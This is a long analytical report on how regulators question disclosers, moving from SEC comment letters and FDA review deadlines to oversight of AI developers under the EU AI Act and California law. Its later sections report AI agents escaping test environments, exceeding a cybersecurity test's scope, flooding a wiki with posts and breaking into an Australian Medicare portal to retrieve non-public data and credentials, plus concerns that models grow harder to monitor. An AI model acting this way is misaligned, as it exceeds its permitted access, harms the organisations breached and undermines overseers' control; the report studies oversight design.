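1. The staff choose which filings to read. By law, they must review every reporting company at least once every three years. They review many companies more often, and they keep their selection criteria secret.
2. If something looks unclear, incomplete or contrary to the accounting rules, they send a comment letter. It may ask for an explanation, an amended filing or fuller disclosure next time. Many reviews end without any comments.
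3. The company replies to each comment in writing. A good explanation is often enough, but the staff can write again if it isn't.
4. Once the company has resolved every comment, the review ends. The staff publish both sides of the correspondence at least 20 business days later.

The SEC staff's questions about an annual report don't delay anything, because investors already have the report. In a share offering, however, the company can't complete its sale until the SEC declares its registration statement effective, and it can request that only after resolving all the staff's comments. If a draft is seriously deficient, the staff postpone their review until the company amends it, according to the SEC's *Division to Release through EDGAR Serious Deficiencies Letters* (2018).

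Companies themselves give the SEC much of this power to delay. A registration statement normally takes effect automatically after 20 days, but companies add a sentence, known as a delaying amendment, that postpones this until the SEC acts. Mondaq's *SEC Staff Address Questions on Pending Filings in Post-Government Shutdown Guidance* describes an exception for companies that left the sentence out while a government shutdown closed the reviewing office. They did not have to add it afterwards, although they still had to avoid material misstatements. Comparing these filings with ordinary ones might help isolate the effect of delay, but companies willing to go ahead without a review probably differ from those that waited.

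The SEC also doesn't judge whether an offering is a good investment, unlike the regulator in the models. Investors make that decision, and the SEC's staff ask questions on their behalf.

### Measuring honesty without knowing the truth

In an experiment, the researcher knows what the sender knew and can count the lies. A researcher reading a company's accounts usually can't, and has to use substitutes, such as whether the company amends its filing or whether the filing gets longer. An amendment means the first version was probably deficient, but the managers may have lied, made a mistake or misread a rule. A longer filing may be more complete or just wordier.

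Researchers can measure informativeness more closely using share prices. Dealers buy shares at a slightly lower price than they sell them for, partly to protect themselves against traders who know more than they do. If that part of the gap shrinks, outsiders probably know more than before. Researchers also use the earnings response coefficient, which measures how strongly a share price reacts to unexpected profits. A stronger reaction suggests investors find the reported profits more believable, though they could be wrong.

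Selection is also a problem, because the staff write to companies whose filings look deficient. A company with an unusually poor report one year will tend to produce a better one the next, whether or not anyone writes to it. The three-year rule helps a little by making some reviews routine, but whether a review leads to a letter still depends on what the staff find.

### What changes after a letter

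Johnston and Petacchi (2017), in *Regulatory Oversight of Financial Reporting*, analysed comment letters, how companies resolved them, and what happened in the share market afterwards. Nearly half the comments concerned accounting, financial reporting or disclosure. In more than 17 per cent of cases, the company amended its filing immediately, often revising the financial statements or their footnotes. After companies resolved the comments, share prices responded more strongly to earnings. The gap between dealers' buying and selling prices includes a part that protects them against better-informed traders, and this part fell.

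The amendments show that questions lead companies to correct their reports, and the market measures suggest that the corrected reports are more informative. Johnston and Petacchi found no increase in the information companies volunteered, so they ruled that out as another explanation. A natural recovery from a bad year could still account for some of the improvement.

The SEC began publishing its comment letters in 2004, which allows a better comparison. Audit Analytics' *Literature Review* describes a study by Miguel Duro, Jonas Heese and Gaizka Ormazabal of how this publicity affected companies' financial reporting. The staff presumably picked out weak filings both before and after the change, so selection would not easily explain a difference between the two periods, but other rules for company accounts were also changing at about that time.

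Publication gives companies a reason to answer more carefully, because investors and lawyers will read the answers. But it is hard to tell from the accounts alone whether companies have become more honest. A drop in restatements, for example, could mean that companies are making fewer mistakes or that they are admitting fewer of them.

The letters themselves provide more direct evidence of candour. Acito, Burks and Johnson, in *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, read what managers wrote when the SEC asked whether an accounting error was large enough to matter. By a traditional rule of thumb, an error matters if it exceeds 5 per cent of earnings. In most cases, the managers admitted that the error exceeded that level, often by a wide margin and in several periods, but concluded that it was immaterial. They were open about a figure that the staff could check, but lenient in judging whether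 it mattered. All these errors had already come to light, however, so the letters don't show how open managers are about errors that nobody has noticed.

Questions can also change how a company misleads investors. *The Switch Up* (Cunningham, Johnson and colleagues, 2016) studied two ways of managing earnings. A company can choose flattering accounting estimates, for example by assuming that more customers will pay their bills. Or it can change the business itself, perhaps by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. The study focused on companies whose earnings just reached a benchmark, since these were the most likely to have managed their earnings. After a comment letter, these companies relied less on accounting estimates and more on changes to the business, and the shift lasted at least two years.

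This study comes closer than most to measuring honesty, though it has to infer manipulation from patterns in the accounts. Recovery from a bad year could explain why the first kind of manipulation fell, but not why the second kind rose. The accounts became more literally accurate, because a company that cuts its research budget reports a real saving. But investors may not have learned any more about how well the business was doing, and the company may have harmed itself to reach its target.

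Researchers can reduce the selection problem by looking at who asks the questions. *Styles of regulators* (Do and Zhang, 2017) used information on individual SEC staff members and found that their personal styles had surprisingly large effects on the content of letters, what it cost companies to put things right and the quality of the companies' financial reports. If similar companies get different examiners by chance, systematic differences between their later reports must come from the examiners. Assignment isn't completely random, because each office handles particular industries, but it probably depends less on suspicion than the decision to send a letter does.

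The staff may also have information from outside the filing. Lerman, Steffen and Zhang, in *Earnings Conference Calls and the SEC Comment Letter Process*, studied letters that refer to what managers said on calls with investors. Li, Rogo and colleagues (2023), in *The SEC’s Use of Voluntary Disclosure for the Oversight of Mandatory Disclosure*, examined how the staff use information that companies volunteer elsewhere. A manager who sounded optimistic on a call may have trouble defending a gloomier figure in the accounts. A letter that points this out adds evidence to the question, so the studies of comment letters measure the combined effect of both.

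### Companies that change before anyone asks

In the cheap-talk models, a sender that foresees a second question changes its first answer. Companies can foresee questions by reading published letters to see what the staff asked their competitors.

Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018), in *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure*, studied the section of an annual report that lists the risks a company faces. They found that companies that had received no letter from the SEC changed this section after it wrote to an industry leader or another competitor. Suspicion can't explain the changes, since SEC staff had not questioned these companies. A new risk in the industry might explain them, because it could prompt both the letter to one company and the changes at the others.

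The study used cosine similarity, which compares how often each word occurs in two documents. This measures how much a company changed its text, but not whether the new version was truer or more complete. It may not have been, because standard wording is less likely to attract a comment letter. A company that copies approved phrases from a competitor may avoid questions without telling investors anything new about itself.

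Bills et al. later found that a letter to one company can also affect what the same audit office's other clients in the industry disclose, including in their footnotes on goodwill (the amount a company paid for another business above the value of its identifiable assets). Industry-wide events explain this pattern less easily, because it depends on which companies share an auditor. But footnote changes are again a measure of disclosure, and don't show whether the underlying valuations became more honest.

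In *SEC Oversight on Climate-Related Disclosures*, Cong, Li and colleagues studied letters about climate change that the SEC sent to companies in 2021 and 2022. They counted word pairs related to climate change and found that companies disclosed more about climate risks in later annual reports. The increase was larger for companies more exposed to climate change. It was also larger for those whose share price had reacted worse when the SEC published the letter, which suggests that companies respond to investors as well as to the SEC. But a count of climate terms measures only how much a company writes about the subject, and the SEC may have chosen companies that were about to write more anyway.

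### Letters before a share offering

The SEC's power to delay matters most when a company sells shares to the public for the first time. Its staff ask these companies many questions, sending each an average of 3.8 letters, according to Lowry, Michaely and Volkova's *Information Revelation Through Regulatory Process* (2016).

Michaely, Lowry and Volkova (2020), in the published version of *Information Revealed through the Regulatory Process*, used a program that sorts text into topics by finding words that tend to occur together. They also measured how much the mix of language differed between documents. With these methods, they matched the staff's concerns with later changes to the prospectus, the document that describes the offering to investors. Companies added disclosure on precisely the topics the staff had raised.

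The most common topic was revenue recognition, the rules on when a company may count a sale as income. When the staff were more worried about a company's revenue recognition, existing owners sold more of their shares in the offering, and the shares were harder to trade and performed worse afterwards. Companies were also more likely to withdraw the offering. Investors did not discover the problem on their own.

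The letters almost certainly didn't cause the poor performance. The staff asked more questions about weaker companies, which suggests that they could tell which companies were cause for concern. Investors who bought in the offering couldn't read the letters, which the SEC publishes only later. They could read the expanded prospectus, but if it had included everything the staff suspected, investors would have paid less for the shares and the later returns should not have been so low. The added text therefore seems to have been relevant but incomplete.

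The withdrawals are harder to interpret. A company that can't answer a question about its revenue may withdraw, just as some makers of dangerous products dropped out in the inspection example when they faced the prospect of a test. But a company may also withdraw because demand for its shares is weak. Every company faced both questions and possible delay, so the study can't show how much each of the two contributed.

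Some critics think the whole process does more harm than good. Alexander Platt, writing on the Columbia Law School blog in January 2025, called the review of first share offerings "a promising target" for anyone looking for wasteful and counterproductive regulation. The studies of comment letters don't settle whether the critics are right, because better disclosure might not justify the delay.

### When the drug regulator has to decide by a date

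Before 1992, the FDA had no deadline for reviewing a new drug. That year, Congress allowed it to collect fees from drug companies in return for faster decisions. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, by 2008 the agency was promising to decide on 90 per cent of new drugs within ten months, or within six for priority drugs. The average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

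The deadline limits the length of each round of review, but not the number of rounds. During a round, the agency can ask the company for more data. If it is not satisfied, it can refuse the application and say what is missing, and the company can resubmit. A refusal counts as a decision, so the agency can meet its deadline without approving the application.

In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) examined the timing of 1,034 drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. Once priority drugs had a six-month deadline, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth, and about twelve times as likely as in the eighth. There was no such peak before the deadline was introduced. The agency had a strong reason to hurry, because missing its targets could have cost it tens of millions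 of dollars in fees.

Whether this haste made the decisions worse is much more controversial. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems. The FDA found errors in their data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported that Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five of the FDA's most serious label warnings, known as black-box warnings, but said that the agency's records were missing others.

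The original figures had shown severe problems with 14 per cent of the drugs approved near a deadline and 3 per cent of the rest. The corrected figures were 15 per cent of 88 drugs and 5 per cent of 226. That is about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few disputed warnings can noticeably change the percentages. Chance still could not easily explain the gap.

In the 2012 study, Carpenter and colleagues extended the analysis to 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. They compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at any other time, adjusting for the disease, the novelty of the drug, its priority status, the year and the company's experience. The ranges in the table are calculated from the study's standard errors.

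| Later event | Near-deadline drugs compared with others | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning | 3.3 times the odds | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 times the odds | 1.5 to 32 |
| Safety alerts | 1.7 times the rate | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| Some dosage form discontinued | 1.5 times the odds | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The range for withdrawals is so wide that we can infer little about the size of the effect from the 6.9 figure. Selection is also a concern, because reviewers are likely to use all the available time on a difficult drug. Carpenter and colleagues tried to deal with this by matching similar drugs, and by comparing near-deadline approvals with approvals at the same stage of review before deadlines existed. They say these checks supported the main result.

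Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 analysis still contained clear errors and left out obvious factors that could explain the pattern. With corrected data and additional controls, they found that the link between time limits and later safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since Nardinelli was an FDA economist and Carpenter was defending his own earlier work. The rush before the deadline is well established, and the harm to safety is plausible but unproven.

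None of these drug studies measures how honest the companies were. A later warning may mean that a company withheld something, that reviewers missed something in its data, or that a rare side effect appeared only when many more people took the drug. Carpenter and colleagues suspect the problem lies in the agency's final weeks of work. In their sample of drugs approved between 1986 and 2006, those under the deadline system were less likely to go to a committee of outside advisers before approval. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff also complained that they had to rush the wording of drug labels. On this account, the deadline reduced the regulator's own inquiries without changing the companies' reports.

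The sample also leaves out drugs that never won approval. Carpenter and colleagues note that a refusal before the deadline often sends the work back to the company, with much less risk to the agency's reputation than a bad approval. To find out whether sending the work back makes reports more honest, researchers would have to compare the first application with the resubmitted one, and check both against what the company knew when it first applied.

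## Who may question AI developers again, and who may hold up a release

Few of the officials who read AI developers' safety reports can hold up a company's plans as the SEC and the FDA can. Public debate often treats three powers as if they were one:

- asking a developer further questions
- stopping a release until the developer answers
- testing the model independently

The models suggest that each power affects a developer's reports differently. The table shows who had each one in December 2026. Only the EU's AI Act gives officials all three, but a release still doesn't have to wait for an answer.

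| Regime | Who may ask again | Can officials hold up a release? | Who may test | Price of a false or incomplete answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission, as often as it needs to | Yes, but only by a separate decision or request | AI Office, or experts the Commission appoints | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Nobody, under the Act itself | No | Outside assessors the developer engages | Up to $1 million per violation |
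| California SB 813 | Nobody | No | Auditors the developer engages | No fine, but an auditor that misrepresents facts may lose its state designation |
| Voluntary commitments | Anyone the developer agrees to answer | No | Anyone the developer lets in | None under the commitment itself |

### Asking again in the European Union

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. *Article 91*, in the Commission's online edition of the Act, lets the Commission demand the documentation that a developer has to keep and any other information it needs to check that the developer is obeying the Act. Each request must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of the possible fines. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before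 the request is sent. The developer must reply, and it remains responsible for the answer even if its lawyers send it. The article does not limit the number of requests.

Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to answer, or whose answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million.

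A developer's answers are therefore not cheap talk. The word "incomplete" covers a developer that reports its good test results and leaves out the bad ones. But an answer is incomplete only in relation to a question, so a developer that fully answers a narrow question can keep quiet about dangers nobody asked about, unless another duty applies, such as the duty to report serious incidents. Each further question widens what the developer has to disclose, so asking again can help here even though it adds nothing in the basic model.

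A developer also risks a fine for years after giving a false answer. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the detailed procedure, gives the Commission five years to impose one. Each new request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time in court. The Commission can also reopen a closed case if it finds that the developer's information was wrong or incomplete. These rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

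### The first two rounds of questions

The Commission sent its first requests within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which is probably too late, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had already received them. The Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September. They were a preliminary step before any formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

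Mondaq describes two sets of letters. One contained questions about safety and security, including outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release, and its recipients included some of the most advanced developers. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

The letters' title, "Simple request for information", is a little misleading. For some AI systems, Mondaq explains, companies don't have to answer a "simple" request, although the Commission can fine them if they answer incorrectly. Article 91 contains no such exception for developers of general-purpose models.

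The AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic again after they disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that companies had answered the first safety questions and that the Office had sent further questions to these two on 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). According to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

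It isn't entirely clear how many rounds of questions there have been. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates the questions about the incidents to October. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* counts two requests to each company and says the Commission received their replies on 24 November. In December, Bloomberg's sources expected the Commission to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

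### Stopping a release in the European Union

Under *Article 93* (European Commission), the Commission may ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, or to withdraw or recall the model. If the developer doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to the same maximum as for a false answer. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could do this "in extreme cases and where necessary" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

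The procedural rules also let the Commission act faster, by ordering interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. These measures may include keeping a model off the market. The Commission can order them only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the developer appears, on a first look at the evidence, to have broken the Act.

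A developer that refuses to answer might meet the second condition, since the Act obliges it to reply, but the Commission would still have to show an urgent risk. An American share offering waits until the SEC is satisfied, whereas a European model release goes ahead unless the Commission intervenes. A slow exchange of letters therefore hurts a company selling shares but not necessarily an AI developer, whose model may already be earning money. The developer faces a fine if it misses the deadline, but it can ask the Commission for more time.

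If a developer proposes measures during a structured dialogue to reduce a large-scale risk, the Commission may make them binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. This resembles the promise not to ask again that helped the regulator in the repair game, but it's weaker because the Commission can reopen a closed case if the developer breaks its commitments, if the information it gave was false, or if the risk changes significantly. The rules don't limit the Commission to these grounds.

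It is also unclear how far the Act applies before a release. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, and Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that lawyers disagree with one another or with the Commission about its scope. The Act has exemptions for research, but Bloomberg's sources said the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment. KultureGeek pointed to Article 55, which requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks, including those from development.

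Even if the Commission wins that argument, its powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model concern the market. It could keep an unreleased model from going on sale, but it is doubtful whether these powers would let it stop the developer from using the model internally.

According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Virkkunen has also suggested a simpler rule, that a company shouldn't release a system it calls very dangerous. This is her opinion, not a legal test, but developers may well consider it when deciding how to describe their models.

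### Testing in the European Union

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to test a model to check whether its developer is obeying the Act, but only if the developer's answers to the Office's questions are insufficient. The Office may also test one of the most capable models to investigate a large-scale risk, without waiting for an insufficient answer. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented.

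Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the office's powers to ask, test and act as designed to escalate in that order. This order makes sense if the aim is to spare honest companies unnecessary tests. In the inspection example, however, a regulator who tested only when she was suspicious got fewer honest reports than one who had committed to testing a fixed share of claims. The AI Office might be able to test some models routinely under its ground for investigating large-scale risks, but Article 92 does not require it to.

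Once the Commission decides to test a model, it can require the developer to give it access to the source code, the model weights (the numbers that determine how a model responds) and the internal tools that the developer's own employees use. It can also make the developer switch off logging of the testers' activity, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation. The developer then can't easily learn which questions the testers asked and prepare the model for the next round. This avoids the problem of the rating agency that audited only what the hedge fund had prepared for it.

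The Commission can appoint outside experts, and must consider whether they have worked for the developer or another provider in at least the previous 12 months. A developer can object to an appointment but can't veto it.

The AI Office may struggle to use these powers often. Before they took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Mätzler notes that the office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. Uuk describes an open letter in which several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers asked EU leaders to fund more capacity to verify developers' claims, for example about computing power and test results. The signatories argued that the most demanding rules still rely on what developers declare about themselves. In the inspection example, lying increased with the regulator's loss from each test,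 so an office with too few testers could get less honest reports even if it never changed its fines.

### California's rules on false statements and audits

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies on published reports instead of questions (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law's strictest duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with very large amounts of computing power. These developers must publish a general plan for managing catastrophic risks and, for each new model, a summary of the risks they assessed and what they found.

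A developer may publish that summary on the day of the release, which leaves no time for anyone to question it first. The Act doesn't let any official demand a fuller version or delay the release in the meantime. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. A developer that learns more later "may file an amended report" but doesn't have to.

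The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists this exception among legislators' changes to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million. The final maximum is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

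That is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the developers it covers. In the inspection example, where a test caught 80 per cent of dangerous products, a penalty deterred lying only if it was at least a quarter of the gain from approval. On the same assumptions, $1 million would deter only lies worth less than $4 million, which a developer with annual revenue of $500 million takes in within three days. This probably understates the deterrent, because one misleading report may contain several violations and a developer also has its reputation to protect, though California doesn't test every claim, which weakens the deterrent.

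Developers can comply with a ban on false statements by being vaguer, as the maker did when it replaced "1.0" with "above 0.3". The required summaries limit this somewhat, but developers choose the wording and may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security.

If an employee responsible for assessing or managing safety risks tells the Attorney General about a serious danger or a breach of the Act, the Act prohibits the developer from punishing them for it. The state may therefore hear from a second person who knows the facts, but only if an employee comes forward.

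In September 2026, California added two laws on outside audits. The first, whose text is in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), covers "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as competent to assess AI risks. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify. An auditor may take payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The second, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) records that it became law on 9 September, the same day as SB 813.

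*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator McNerney's office, called SB 813 the first framework of its kind in the United States. But SB 813 states that no company has to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit before it releases a model. Developers have some reason to volunteer, because a court hearing a claim about harm may take an audit into account. However, a developer with something to hide can decline an audit, and one that expects a good result can choose its auditor.

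Other states' rules start later. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 introduces audits from 2028.

### Testing and access that developers agree to

The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it gives no official the legal power to demand a second answer or stop a release. Pre-release testing by the British and American government institutes also depends on the developer's cooperation. The institutes can find dangers that the developer missed or left out of its report. But a developer that dislikes their questions can release the model before they finish testing, or decline to share the next one.

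AI developers have also pledged to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. These evaluators could see evidence before the company decides what to report. If they could see every test, they could also count the tests, which would ease the suspicion of hidden tests that Dai, Fudenberg and Pei described.

How much evaluators help depends on the terms they work under. An evaluator that needs the company's permission to publish may add nothing to the company's own report, and one the company can dismiss at any time may hesitate to criticise it. So a regulator would want to know who chooses and pays the evaluators, what they are allowed to see, and whether they can speak to her directly.

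Even an evaluator with full access and complete freedom to speak can only examine and report. Eső and Fong's regulator could wait for two reports to match. But if an embedded evaluator and a developer disagree about whether a model is safe, the developer's pledge to host the evaluator doesn't by itself delay the release.

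## What the results imply for AI developers' safety reports

Nobody designed these models with AI developers in mind, so applying one to a developer is an inference. It holds only if the developer's interests and evidence are like those of the sender in the model. The same developer may fit one model before a release and another after an accident.

### When the developer wants a release whatever the danger

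If a developer wants to release its system no matter how dangerous it is, and nobody can check the developer's answers, a regulator who can only allow or block the release learns nothing by asking repeatedly.

Real developers are probably less one-sided. A catastrophe could ruin the company that caused it, so a developer that expected one would presumably want to hold back too. It would then resemble the biased maker on the 0-to-1 scale, whose single report is vague but useful. A close race weakens the incentive to wait, because even a developer that knows the risk is high gains little by waiting if a rival is about to release something equally dangerous.

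The more one-sided the developer is, the more the regulator has to rely on tests, penalties or other informants. In the inspection example, a test that caught 80 per cent of dangerous products led about four fifths of their makers to admit the danger. Tests of AI systems may well catch fewer. Winter and Bullock (2026) note in *Radical Optionality* that even the people who create an AI system may not know at first what it can do.

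If the test in the example caught only 30 per cent, the penalty would have to exceed 2.3 times the developer's gain from release to deter any lying. At 80 per cent, a quarter of the gain was enough. Even with the larger penalty, about 62 per cent of developers with dangerous systems would lie, compared with 21 per cent under the stronger test, because waiting for a weak test is worthwhile only if many of the claims are false. A penalty also can't make a developer report a danger it hasn't discovered.

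### Before a release and after an accident

Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko's results on timing suggest that a developer's reports will change from one stage to the next. Before a release, the developer usually wants the regulator to act sooner than she would choose. If it told her exactly how much more testing the system needed, she could insist on all of it. The theory therefore predicts a coarse report, such as "ready" or "not ready". This assumes that the developer already knows how much more testing the system needs, that the regulator can still postpone the release, and that vague reports are not penalized.

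After a release, the developer usually wants any halt or recall to come late. In the timing model, a sender with this bias tells the truth, but only on the date it prefers. This result assumes that the bias is fairly small and that the report affects only the date of the decision. A real accident report can also affect fines and lawsuits, so even a late one may leave things out.

A frank account of an accident is therefore weak evidence that the same developer will be frank before its next release. The regulator most needs precision when she can't undo the release. A developer can withdraw a system that runs on its own servers. But as Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, nobody can recall the copies if the developer publishes the weights.

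### Other people who know the facts

Eső and Fong's regulator could wait for two reports to match because both companies knew the facts and wanted opposite outcomes. Few potential informants about an AI system meet both conditions. A rival knows its own systems but may never have tested the developer's, and it may welcome the delay that a disagreement causes. An employee may know the facts but want a quick release as much as the employer does, in which case matching reports are weak evidence. An outside evaluator knows only what it can learn with the access it has.

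Evaluators sometimes have evidence of their own. According to OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute told the company on 3 August 2026 that models from OpenAI and another laboratory had exceeded the permitted scope of a cybersecurity test. The institute didn't have to rely on either developer's account, but it could see only what happened inside that test.

Outsiders can also find evidence without any access. In September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki. The researchers had rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history. A day later, OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers' evidence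 had left OpenAI with nothing to gain by staying silent, so no regulator had to wait for two reports to match.

Such researchers need a reason to investigate. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) models commentators who can either pay to investigate a developer or guess whether its product is safe. Under the model's payoffs, if a guess is right half the time and users follow the advice, investigating is worthwhile only if it costs less than half the sum of the reputation gained by being right and the reputation lost by being wrong. When commentators do investigate, users avoid unsafe systems, so a developer gains by building a safe one whenever its adoption is worth more to the developer than the extra expense. But developers in this model choose only how safely to build, not what to tell people, so the results concern safety more than honesty.

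### Questions that developers would rather avoid

If a developer admits that one of a system's safeguards has failed and says it can fix the problem, the regulator will naturally ask which safeguard. In Baliga and Sjöström's repair game, a question like this destroyed the admission's credibility, because a maker whose product was beyond repair could say the same thing and name any fault. Similarly, a developer whose system is dangerous throughout could blame one faulty filter, replace it and carry on.

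The comparison holds only if the regulator can't check the developer's answer and would treat the developer more leniently for giving a specific one. If she can use logs or tests to confirm which safeguard failed, asking the follow-up question would expose the false claim, so she should ask it.

Follow-up questions can also discourage partial admissions in a simpler way. A developer that expects twenty questions about an incident may say nothing until it can answer all of them. A regulator could reduce this delay by promising not to punish a developer for an incomplete early notice, as long as the developer corrects it promptly. However, a developer could abuse the promise by sending a vague notice and delaying the details.

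Expecting questions can also discourage testing. In the disclosure example, makers who had to hand over every result stopped testing because they were better off not knowing the results. This would apply to AI developers only if the regulator could neither see how thoroughly they had tested nor require them to test.

OpenAI has searched extensively for incidents involving its agents since one of its tests led to an attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It has informed more than 100 organisations of such incidents and said it was spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that his company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no similar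 breaches of Australian government sites, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

OpenAI's search doesn't fit the prediction that fear of questions stops developers from looking. But OpenAI was already under intense scrutiny when the search began, and the apologies and hearings that followed may deter a developer that nobody suspects from searching. The two companies also described their searches in different units, so an outsider can't tell which search was more thorough. A regulator could ask each company what share of its past test runs it had checked, and how.

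### The Medicare portal

Australia's Medicare case shows how long a developer can know something before a government does. OpenAI was running an agent internally, without its usual safeguards, to research public spending on medicines. Early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States), the agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public data.

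In November, the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on them for its timeline, which lets us break down the delay before Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 23 September.

| Period in 2026 | Length | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June to 12 August | 55 days | Apparently nobody |
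| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI |
| 10 to 23 September | 13 days | OpenAI and a growing number of officials |

OpenAI could have deliberately withheld the information only in the middle period, which began by 12 August, when its security team had recorded the incident. Hashim (2026), in *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI’s Australia incident*, called the delay the clearest evidence yet that the company wasn't identifying and disclosing such incidents properly. Failing to identify an incident and failing to disclose it are separate problems. Only better monitoring, not a duty to report promptly, could have shortened the first 55 days.

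The government was slow too. OpenAI wrote to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and Services Australia didn't notice the email for almost 36 hours. Its staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Government staff also worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready to.

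The theory of hard evidence makes it a little surprising that OpenAI reported the breach at all. If nobody else has noticed a break-in, a developer that stays silent about it looks the same as one with nothing to report. A developer that cared only about avoiding trouble, and was sure that nobody would find out, would therefore have kept quiet. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at the hearing on 6 October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

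Perhaps OpenAI wasn't sure. The report on the wiki had come out less than a week before the email, and the timing model predicts that a sender will speak sooner if the receiver might hear the news another way. But OpenAI may also have thought it had a duty to warn Services Australia, or that its lawyers would insist on a warning, and the order of events doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

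It also does not explain the 29-day delay. Kwon said that the company "wanted to understand more of the facts" before it spoke to those affected. He also said that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. A developer deliberately postponing bad news would have produced the same delay. OpenAI's internal messages from those four weeks might distinguish between these explanations, but the documents tabled in parliament came from the government's side.

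OpenAI's account also changed. In the September email, its security team wrote that a review had found no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials. In a later public statement, quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved from Services Australia, but still said that the model hadn't accessed individual patient or client records.

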